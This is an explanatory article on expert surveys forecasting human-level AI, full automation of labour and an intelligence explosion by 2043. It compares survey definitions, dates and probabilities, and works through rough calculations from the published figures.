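# Expert forecasts of an intelligence explosion and of AI capabilities by 2043

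## What is an intelligence explosion, and who has been asked about it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that progress becomes much faster than it was under human researchers. Nobody has observed one. What exists is a collection of forecasts: since the early 2010s, and on a large scale since 2016, a few research groups have asked AI researchers how likely such a loop is, and when machines might reach the level of ability that could start it. The subject has moved from the fringe of the field towards its centre. In September 2026 Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published a paper under the title *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

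### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones. Progress would then be faster than human engineers could match, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

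Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good was partly answering people who saw no point in building intelligent machines. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no use in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

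That last guess matters a lot for the surveys, because the three steps begin with a machine already far better than anyone alive. How long it would take to get there from a machine that is only as good as people is a separate question. Good also didn't say how fast the process would go. When AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same, this is an example of recursive self-improvement. It may or may not accelerate. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress can slow down even though every machine is better than the last. Researchers still disagree about whether it would accelerate.

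### Three meanings of the term

To ask respondents about an intelligence explosion, researchers had to define it as something people could assign a probability to. They have done this in at least three ways.

One version concerns the speed of technological progress as a whole. It appears in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. They then rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording and the results of the 2023 wave. In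 a companion question, respondents give the probability of "explosive progress" two years and thirty years after machines overtake people. The term means a dramatic increase in the rate of global technological improvement, for example tenfold, as a result of machine intelligence.

In another version, an intelligence explosion is a rapid widening of the gap between AI and people. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used the term this way in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reported the first wave of ESPAI. Respondents to that survey also estimate how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans two years after first overtaking them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked a similar question a few years earlier, which they described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked how likely machine intelligence was to greatly surpass every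 human in most professions, again within two years and also within thirty.

The third meaning depends on whether AI development still needs people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and defined the term for them when it first came up. In their definition, AI develops more advanced AI, which does the same again, faster and better each time, so capabilities grow exponentially. Past a certain point, the process sustains itself and no longer requires human intervention. The definition doesn't specify a deadline or a multiple such as ten.

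One of these outcomes can happen without another. Technology might advance ten times faster while human scientists still choose the problems and approve the experiments, which would satisfy the first definition but not the third. Or AI might be vastly better than people at every task, but overall technological progress might speed up by much less than tenfold because clinical trials and new power stations still take years. A probability given for one meaning therefore does not apply to the others. Respondents may not always distinguish between the meanings. Field and colleagues found that their interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way.

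### HLMI and FAOL

Two of the three meanings involve a period that starts when machines overtake people, so the definition of that moment affects everything measured from it. ESPAI defines the moment in two ways.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task, from drafting contracts to wiring houses, better and more cheaply than human workers. The questionnaire excludes work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and defines HLMI by what is feasible, not what people adopt. A hospital that keeps its surgeons because patients prefer them would therefore not delay HLMI.

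Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines could outperform workers in every occupation except plumbing, FAOL would not yet have arrived. Grace and colleagues point out that the two conditions are very similar, since an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks.

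Müller and Bostrom were the first to use the abbreviation HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is. They wanted a new term because existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", might associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues kept the term but required the machine to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The older definition is easier to meet, so it should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. The two definitions still get mixed up because they share a label. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses Müller and Bostrom's wording in a comparison of ESPAI results.

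### How to read the numbers

Most of the figures in this literature are medians or means. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. With dates, the two can differ greatly. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 2040 while the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000. Nobody could pick a year much before the present, but a few people could pick years many centuries away, and their answers made the mean four decades later than the median.

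A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes some other event has happened. A researcher who expects HLMI no sooner than 2150 can still say that explosive progress would be 60% likely within two years of it. Multiplying a conditional forecast by the probability of the event it assumes gives the probability that both happen. Suppose someone gives HLMI by 2043 a 50% chance, and explosive progress within two years of HLMI a 20% chance whenever HLMI comes. Their probability that HLMI arrives by 2043 and explosive progress follows within two years is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

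HLMI dates are also conditional, though in a weaker sense. Respondents to the questionnaire must assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, a condition AI Impacts repeated beside the dates in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The forecasts therefore exclude scenarios such as a war that shuts down the world's laboratories.

The aggregate forecast takes a little more explaining. Each ESPAI respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve through the three points (a gamma distribution, in the terms of statistics), which gives that person's probability for every year in between and beyond. They then take the mean of all the curves, year by year:

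F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i gives that the event will have happened by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2043 at 10%, 30% and 80%, the aggregate forecast for that year is 40%, although the median is 30%. So "researchers give a 50% chance by year X" means that their probabilities for year X average 50%, not that half of them expect the event by then.

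### Why 2043

Nothing in particular is due to happen in 2043. The year recurs because two groups looked twenty years ahead from 2023.

AI Impacts ran the third ESPAI in October 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A new set of questions listed eleven traits, such as the ability to talk like a human expert on most topics and a tendency to take actions to attain power. For each trait, respondents estimated the chance that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have it. Some of the timing questions also covered 2043. Half of the respondents were given fixed dates for these questions, usually ten, twenty and fifty years ahead, and estimated the probability for each date.

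In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, held an essay contest on the future of AI and asked entrants for the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043. AGI is a looser term than HLMI. People use it for AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but they disagree about where the threshold lies. One entry put the probability of a transformative form of AGI below 1%.

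### The main surveys

Müller and Bostrom trace polling on these questions back to the early 1970s, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at adult human level. He also asked about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover". Later polls were small and mostly took place at conferences. One covered 21 people at a meeting on artificial general intelligence in 2009, and another covered 35 at a different conference in 2011. Müller and Bostrom polled a wider range of people, in four groups that included philosophers of AI and the hundred most cited authors in the field.

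ESPAI differs from earlier surveys in scale and method. AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues. At first these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, and AI Impacts added four more venues in 2023. It has kept most of its questions nearly identical from wave to wave so that the answers are comparable. Researchers answered the latest wave in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019, between the first two waves, with some of the 2016 respondents and some new ones.

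The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025, instead returns to a standing panel every few months. It polls members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually not specialists in the subject) as well as experts. Many of its forecasts can be checked within a few years. In the round described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, panellists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

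| Survey | When | Who answered | Respondents | What they had to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Attendees of conferences on AI theory and on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, 100 most cited AI authors | 170 | Year of HLMI (older definition); chance of superintelligence 2 and 30 years later; effect on humanity |
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | HLMI and FAOL dates; three questions on an intelligence explosion; 32 narrower milestones; effects |
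| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, some re-contacted from 2016 | About 300 | Date of human-level machine intelligence; nearer milestones |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | Largely as in 2016 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | As before, with 39 tasks and the traits of AI systems in 2043 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | HLMI and FAOL dates; pace of progress; effects |
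| LEAP | Since 2025, in repeated rounds | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Several hundred experts; varies by round | Benchmark scores, speed of AI progress, effects on society |

The ESPAI totals count everyone whose answers entered the analysis, but AI Impacts gives each person only a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received 1,714 answers on the date of HLMI, 774 on FAOL and about 650 on each trait of AI systems in 2043. The questions on an intelligence explosion went to far fewer people, and each drew between 281 and 299 answers, roughly a tenth of the total number of respondents.

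## How likely do researchers think human-level AI is by 2043?

In their latest answers, researchers on average put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at slightly over one half, if "human-level" means HLMI. The aggregate forecast for HLMI in the December 2024 wave of ESPAI reaches 50% in 2042. The forecast for FAOL does not reach 50% until 2098, and its probability by 2043 is about one in seven. AI Impacts does not know why two such similar conditions produce such different dates.

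Both 2024 dates are second-hand figures from Portfolio, which took them from the AI Impacts report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, though they fit the report's subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, which is a long time in this field.

### From dates to a probability for 2043

The year in which a forecast reaches 50% is only one point on a curve, and the probability for 2043 is the height of the curve in that year. A straight line gives a rough estimate. It starts at 0% in the year of the survey and rises to 50% in the headline year:

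P(2043) ≈ 50% × (2043 − s) / (m − s)

Here s is the year of the survey and m is the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. In the 2023 wave, for example, m is 2047 for HLMI. The line rises 50 percentage points in 24 years, and 2043 is 20 years after the survey, so the estimate for 2043 is 50% × 20/24, or about 42%. The table below applies the same calculation to every wave. The dates for the first three waves are from Grace and colleagues.

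| ESPAI wave | HLMI reaches 50% | FAOL reaches 50% | HLMI by 2043 (rough) | FAOL by 2043 (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 30% | 11% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 28% | 7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 42% | 11% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | just over 50% | 13% |

Portfolio gives the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give it as 2060. The difference is trivial, and Grace and colleagues also describe the forecast as 37 years away, which would be 2059.

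Grace and colleagues also report when some of the curves reached 10%, which lets us check the straight line. For HLMI, the 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and the 2023 curve in 2027. The line gives about 9% and 8% for those years, so it is slightly too low. The line is further off for FAOL, where the 2023 curve reached 10% in 2037 but the line is still below 8%. Starting from that 10% point instead raises the chance of FAOL by 2043 from 11% to about 13%. The 2024 figure for FAOL is probably a little low for the same reason.

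These checks cover only the early part of the curves, so the rough figures could be off by several points. An error of that size would be small next to the difference between HLMI and FAOL, and it wouldn't hide the rise in the HLMI figure after 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2060. The straight line then gives about 29% for 2043, close to the figures for the ESPAI waves before and after it.

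The HLMI figures also assume that science continues without major disruption, so anyone who thinks a serious disruption before 2043 is a real possibility should lower them. For example, a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule out HLMI by then lowers the headline figure from 52% to about 47% (0.9 × 52%).

### How the dates have moved

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 survey, which gave 2061, and the 2022 survey, which gave 2060. Zhang and colleagues also got 2060 in 2019, using a slightly easier definition that counts machines able to do "almost every" task. They found that the researchers they contacted for the first time that year and the respondents to the 2016 survey had similar beliefs about the progress of advanced AI.

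The date then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year. The 2022 survey closed that August, and the next one opened in October 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI drew much public attention. Grace and colleagues mention these events as background, but their data cannot show which, if any, changed people's minds.

AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023, which could explain the shift in forecasts, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. They also tested whether the shift could be due to chance, using the respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability. Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers, gave a p-value of 0.0001 for HLMI. If opinion had not changed, a difference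 at least this large would appear in about one in ten thousand surveys. The p-value for FAOL was 0.0052.

The 2024 survey moved the forecast date for HLMI another five years earlier. Researchers expected HLMI in 38 years in the 2022 survey, but in 18 years in the 2024 survey. The surveys were about two and a half years apart, so the time remaining would have fallen by only that much if the forecast date had stayed the same.

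The FAOL date has changed less steadily. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. Small changes of opinion can move such distant dates by many years, because the probability curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%. In 2022, the forecasts were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL, a difference of 104 years. By 2024, the difference was 56 years.

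Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less than either. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date came forward by one year. Most of those tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates could not come forward as far.

### A check from the pace of past progress

ESPAI has a third, indirect way of estimating when machines will match people. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest and estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance it has covered since they started. The analysts then assume that progress will continue at the same pace.

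If a researcher has spent ten years on machine translation and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance that remained when she began, the other two thirds would take another twenty years at the same rate. In the 2023 survey, the median projection of this kind was 19 years, or 2042. That is fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but far from the 93 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

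This agreement gives some support to the HLMI date, because respondents had to think about work they knew well and did not have to name a year. However, the projection covers one area at a time, and a date for a typical area will be too early for HLMI, which requires machines to be better at everything, including the slowest areas. The calculation also ignores acceleration, so the projected dates would be too late if progress kept speeding up. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

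### Disagreement behind the average

An average of 50% could mean that every respondent gave 50%, or that half gave 95% and the other half 5%. Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual curves beside the aggregate, and the curves were spread widely for both HLMI and FAOL. AI Impacts said in its summary of the 2023 results that individuals "disagreed a lot".

The published charts show a 95% confidence interval around the aggregate curve, which indicates how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. The interval is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because the 2023 sample was larger, Grace and colleagues explain. More responses would narrow it even if researchers disagreed as much as ever, so the charts can make researchers seem to agree more than they do.

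The early part of the curve is especially easy to misread. In the 2023 forecast, the average probability of HLMI by 2027 was 10%. This doesn't necessarily mean that researchers in general saw a small chance of it within four years, because the average would also have been 10% if one respondent in eight had given 80% and the rest had given zero. A minority with very short timelines can account for most of the probability in the first few years, and a minority with very long ones can lower the curve later on.

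For FAOL, the 2016 survey gives a clearer idea of what a typical respondent thought. Grace and colleagues reported median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. At least half of those who answered therefore put the 10% point in 2066 or later, so they gave FAOL at most a 10% chance of arriving by 2043. The three figures also show how unsure individual respondents were. Someone who gave exactly these answers would be 80% confident that FAOL will arrive between 2066 and 2216.

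### Surveys with other definitions

Some surveys found even odds of human-level AI by around 2043 long before ESPAI did, because they used a less demanding definition. Müller and Bostrom's survey, run in 2012 and 2013, defined it as machines that could do most professions about as well as a typical person, and the median date respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) arrived at almost the same year using a different method in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In 2018 they surveyed people attending ICML, IJCAI (another large AI conference) and a conference on human-level AI. They asked what share of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do could feasibly be automated, and when that share would grow. The median answer was that 21.5% of these tasks could already be automated. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to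 automate 90% of them within 25 years, by 2043.

For 99% of tasks, the median forecast was 50 years, or 2068. Respondents therefore expected progress from 90% to 99% to take as long as progress from 21.5% to 90%. HLMI requires AI to do every task, which is harder still. If these respondents were right about the shape of the curve, AI could do most paid work by 2043 and still be decades away from HLMI. But the 2024 ESPAI respondents gave even odds that AI could do every task by about the date the 2018 group gave for 90% of tasks. The comparison is loose because the samples differ, and because the 2018 figure is a median answer while the 2024 figure is the point at which an averaged curve crosses 50%.

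Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Its target differed from those of the earlier polls. It asked about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI would exist by about 2031. Only 3.9% thought it could never be built.

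This is far more optimistic than anything in ESPAI, but it is weak evidence about HLMI. The sample is small, and the definition leaves out physical work and does not require machines to be better than people at everything. Respondents also picked a period from a list instead of giving probabilities, so someone who thought AGI was 55% likely within five years would count the same as someone who was certain. The answers are also a little odd. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it exists or will exist within five years, so at least 18% must have said both. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon or believe it has already happened.

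### LEAP's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026, and the panel gave later dates than ESPAI's respondents. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047.

The 2050 date is a conditional forecast that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. For an expert who gave exactly these two answers, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. It reaches 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The two medians are not enough to work out how long after, because that depends on how quickly the expert's probability rises after 2050.

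The same reasoning gives a probability below 40% for 2043, or about 28% if the probability rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 to 40% in 2050. This estimate is even rougher than the ESPAI estimates, partly because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

LEAP's target is easier to reach than HLMI in some respects and harder in others. LEAP's AGI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. That leaves out electricians and surgeons, whom HLMI includes, and should make LEAP's AGI come earlier, especially if robotics lags behind software. But the 90th-percentile standard is stricter than HLMI's comparison with human workers in general. LEAP also requires a majority of the panel to accept that AGI exists, whereas HLMI arrives when machines are able to do the work, even if nobody recognises it at the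 time. Judging by the Cybernews answers, reaching a majority could take a while, since some researchers think AGI is already here and most of their colleagues do not.

LEAP's experts forecast a later date than ESPAI's, even though they answered about sixteen months after the last ESPAI respondents and had seen more of what AI systems can do. The difference must therefore come from the question, the people on the panel, or both, rather than from older information, but the published medians aren't enough to tell which.

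### Forecasts from outside the surveys

Grace and colleagues also compare their dates with other people's judgement-based forecasts, which cluster around the HLMI date and are all much earlier than the FAOL date. The forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043. Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 and Holden Karnofsky gave 2060; both have written at length on AI timelines. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median was 2039 in 2023 and had dropped to 2031 by 2025. ESPAI's date also moved earlier. These forecasts concern several versions of human-level or transformative AI, so small differences between them mean little.

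Forecasts from explicit models vary far more. The biological anchors model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when developers could afford it. Its median date is 2052. A model based on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) gives 2064. The semi-informative priors model relies on how long people have tried to build such AI without success, and its median is later than 2100. A model that counts the research insights still needed has a median later than the year 3000.

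All four models give human-level AI by 2043 a less than 50% chance, and the last gives it a very low one. Each model turns an assumption about what is missing, such as computing power or insights, into a date, and the dates span a thousand years because the assumptions differ. The models therefore don't count as four separate pieces of evidence against the researchers' forecasts. Researchers who answer ESPAI make a similar assumption without having to state it, which may be one reason their individual curves are so far apart.

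## How likely do researchers think an intelligence explosion is?

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median researcher gave explosive progress a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. Other respondents read an argument for an intelligence explosion, and their median rating of the chance that it was broadly correct was "about even chance". Combining the forecasts for explosive progress with the forecast for HLMI gives a roughly 16% chance of explosive progress by 2043. AI Impacts did not ask for that figure, and it depends on several assumptions.

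ESPAI has included three questions on an intelligence explosion since 2016. In 2023, AI Impacts asked each participant at most one of them. The table shows the median answers reported by Grace and colleagues, with the number of respondents in brackets. The comparison runs from 2016 to 2023 because Portfolio's account of the December 2024 wave covers HLMI dates and catastrophic risk, not these questions.

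| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

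### Is the argument broadly correct?

This question gives respondents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents choose one of five bands for the probability that the argument is "broadly correct". Grace and colleagues published the full answers for 2016, and AI Impacts published those for 2023.

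| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Researchers as a group lean slightly against the argument. In 2023, 47% chose one of the two lower bands and 29% chose one of the two upper bands. The median falls near the bottom of the middle band, at about 43% if answers within that band were spread evenly. The mean is about 44% if each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, compared with 43% in 2016.

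A respondent can accept this argument without expecting an intelligence explosion, because the argument is only about what the loop could do if AI did nearly all research and development. Someone who thinks people will always do a large part of research could still choose "quite likely". Someone else might think a tenfold speed-up is possible but expect a shortage of chips to prevent it.

Many respondents may have thought the condition was a long way off. In the 2016 survey, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher. The median estimate was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Grace and colleagues report that the estimated date had moved earlier by 2023.

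The word "broadly" is also open to interpretation. A researcher might agree that AI will speed up its own development but expect the tenfold increase to take fifteen years. She would have to decide for herself whether an argument that it will take less than five years is "broadly" correct.

In one chart caption, Grace and colleagues treat agreement with the argument as a prediction, writing that since 2016 a majority have thought there was at least about an even chance that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. But HLMI is not in the question, which also gives no starting date for the five years. The majority also depends on including people who gave the argument about an even chance of being right. In 2023, 53% gave it about an even chance or better and 71% gave it about an even chance or worse, with the middle group counted in both figures.

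### Explosive progress after HLMI

The question about explosive progress is closer to a forecast. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then give separate probabilities that technological progress will speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years or within thirty years of HLMI.

The thirty years include the first two, so someone who gave both median answers would put 20% on explosive progress in the first two years after HLMI, 60% on the next twenty-eight, and 20% on later or never. This person thinks it probably won't happen in the first two years, but gives it a higher chance per year in that period (ten percentage points) than over the next twenty-eight years (about two).

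The two probabilities can describe very different events. For progress to become ten times faster in two years, its rate would have to more than triple each year. Over thirty years, the rate would only have to grow by 8% a year (1.08^30 ≈ 10), which few people would call an explosion. Some respondents who gave a high probability for thirty years may have had a steady acceleration in mind and others a sudden jump, but we can't tell from their answers.

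Progress could also become explosive without AI improving AI. If HLMI allowed companies to run a hundred million artificial scientists, technology might advance ten times faster even if none of them worked on AI. The factor of ten is only an example, so a respondent could count a fivefold increase as dramatic.

Researchers disagreed widely about the chance of explosive progress even in the first two years. According to Grace and colleagues, at least a quarter of respondents in 2016 put it at 5% or less, and at least a quarter put it at 50% or more.

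After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues described explosive progress as "possible but improbable". That fits the two-year medians, the only ones they discussed in the main text. The 80% figure for thirty years appeared in a supplementary table. In the later paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues concluded that, overall, the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave "substantial credence to the possibility". The medians had hardly changed, so the two descriptions differ mostly in emphasis.

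A straight line between the median forecasts for two and thirty years after HLMI gives a probability of about 26% for explosive progress within five years. Respondents asked about the argument, which also concerns a period of about five years, gave it roughly 43%. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. The forecast would be lower if some people believe that the loop could make progress ten times faster but doubt that it will. Other differences in wording may have contributed, since the argument starts from AI doing nearly all research and does not mention HLMI.

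### AI that is vastly better than humans

For the remaining question, respondents again assume HLMI and estimate the chance of machine intelligence that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median estimate for within two years of HLMI was 10% in every wave, and in 2016 the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

These medians are lower than those for explosive progress at both two and thirty years. This is surprising given Good's argument, in which far more intelligent machines come first and faster invention follows. If events had to happen in that order, vastly better AI would be at least as likely as explosive progress by any given date.

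The answers make more sense if technological progress can speed up without AI that is vastly better than people. A company with an AI that is only competent at engineering could make many copies of it, and together the copies might design new products very quickly. "All professions" is also a demanding condition, because AI that was vastly better than people at chip design but only slightly better at nursing would not meet it.

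The note about cost, by contrast, makes the condition easier to meet, because a long fall in prices would be enough. If the price of running a given AI system halved every two years, the system would be more than 30,000 times cheaper after thirty years. HLMI is already cheaper than human workers when it arrives, so by then it would surely count as vastly cheaper, even if it never became more capable. A median of only 60% suggests that many respondents were thinking mainly about capability, or did not expect prices to fall nearly so far.

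Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey had the same median of 10% within two years, but a median of 75% within thirty years. They asked about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, which should raise the probability because it is easier to achieve than superiority in all professions. But their definition of HLMI sets a lower starting point, which should reduce the probability because machines would have further to go. We can't tell from the wording which difference matters more.

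The respondents also differed, since Müller and Bostrom's included people from conferences on artificial general intelligence. This difference or the wording could explain why their answers for thirty years are higher than ESPAI's 50% to 60%.

### Why the answers hardly changed

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but none of the medians on an intelligence explosion changed. The only one that has changed since 2016 is the probability of vastly better AI within thirty years, which rose from 50% to 60% by 2022, while the HLMI date moved by only one year.

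Two of the questions concern what happens after HLMI, whenever it comes, so a researcher can change their forecast for HLMI from 2060 to 2047 without expecting events to move faster afterwards. Researchers learned a lot about what AI systems could do from the chatbots released between the two surveys. They probably learned less about how much HLMI would speed up research, because there was no HLMI to observe.

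People often answer questions like these with round numbers, so the median can also stay at a popular number even when many respondents change their minds. Suppose 40% of respondents answer below 20%, 25% answer exactly 20%, and 35% answer above 20%. If 14% of all respondents then changed their answers from 5% to 50%, the median would still be 20%, although the mean would rise by about six points.

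The full answers about the argument are a better check for change than the median. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely. The share in the two lower bands fell from 50% to 47%, but with fewer than 300 answers in each survey, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The same is true of small changes in the other questions. Opinion on an intelligence explosion therefore seems to have been fairly stable, though the surveys were too small to detect a shift of a few points.

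Researchers now expect HLMI sooner, so even if their views of what follows it have stayed the same, their views together imply a higher chance of explosive progress by any given year.

### A rough estimate for 2043

The calculation in this part is arithmetic based on the survey answers, and no respondent gave the result. It divides the years up to 2043 into periods in which HLMI might arrive. For each period, it multiplies the chance that HLMI arrives then by the chance that explosive progress follows by 2043. The estimate is the sum of these products:

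P(explosive progress by 2043) = Σ P(HLMI arrives in period i) × P(explosive progress by 2043 | HLMI arrives in period i)

The vertical bar means "given that". In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Drawing straight lines from 0% in 2023 through those two points gives 38% by 2041 and 42% by 2043.

The lines for explosive progress run from 0% when HLMI arrives to 20% after two years and 80% after thirty. If HLMI arrived in 2034, nine years would remain until 2043, and the chance of explosive progress by then would be 20% + 60% × 7/28, or 35%.

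| HLMI arrives | Chance of that | Years left until 2043 | Average chance of explosive progress by 2043 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2027 | 10% | 16–20 | 54% | 5.4% |
| 2027–2041 | 28% | 2–16 | 35% | 9.8% |
| 2041–2043 | 4% | 0–2 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Total by 2043 | 42% | | | 15.6% |

The result is about 16%. The chance that explosive progress happens both by 2043 and within two years of HLMI is half of this, about 8%. That is closer to what most people mean by an intelligence explosion. The same method gives about a 10% chance of AI that is vastly better than humans by 2043.

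The estimate for explosive progress falls from 16% to about 11% with the 2022 HLMI forecast, and rises to about 19% with the December 2024 forecast, which reaches 50% in 2042. The 19% figure assumes that the 2024 respondents would have given the same medians for explosive progress as the 2023 respondents, and that the probability of HLMI rises in a straight line from 0% in 2024 to 50% in 2042. The estimates differ almost entirely because the surveys give different dates for HLMI.

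The estimate changes much more if full automation of labor (FAOL) replaces HLMI. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave FAOL a 10% chance of happening by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and with those dates the estimate falls to about 5%. HLMI is the natural choice because the question about explosive progress refers to it, but the two conditions are so similar that this gap makes it hard to be confident in 16%.

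The calculation also assumes that explosive progress cannot begin before HLMI, but it might, because AI could take over research while machines still did physical work poorly. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper about it by 2042, five years before they expected HLMI. If AI at that stage could make progress explosive, the estimate would be too low.

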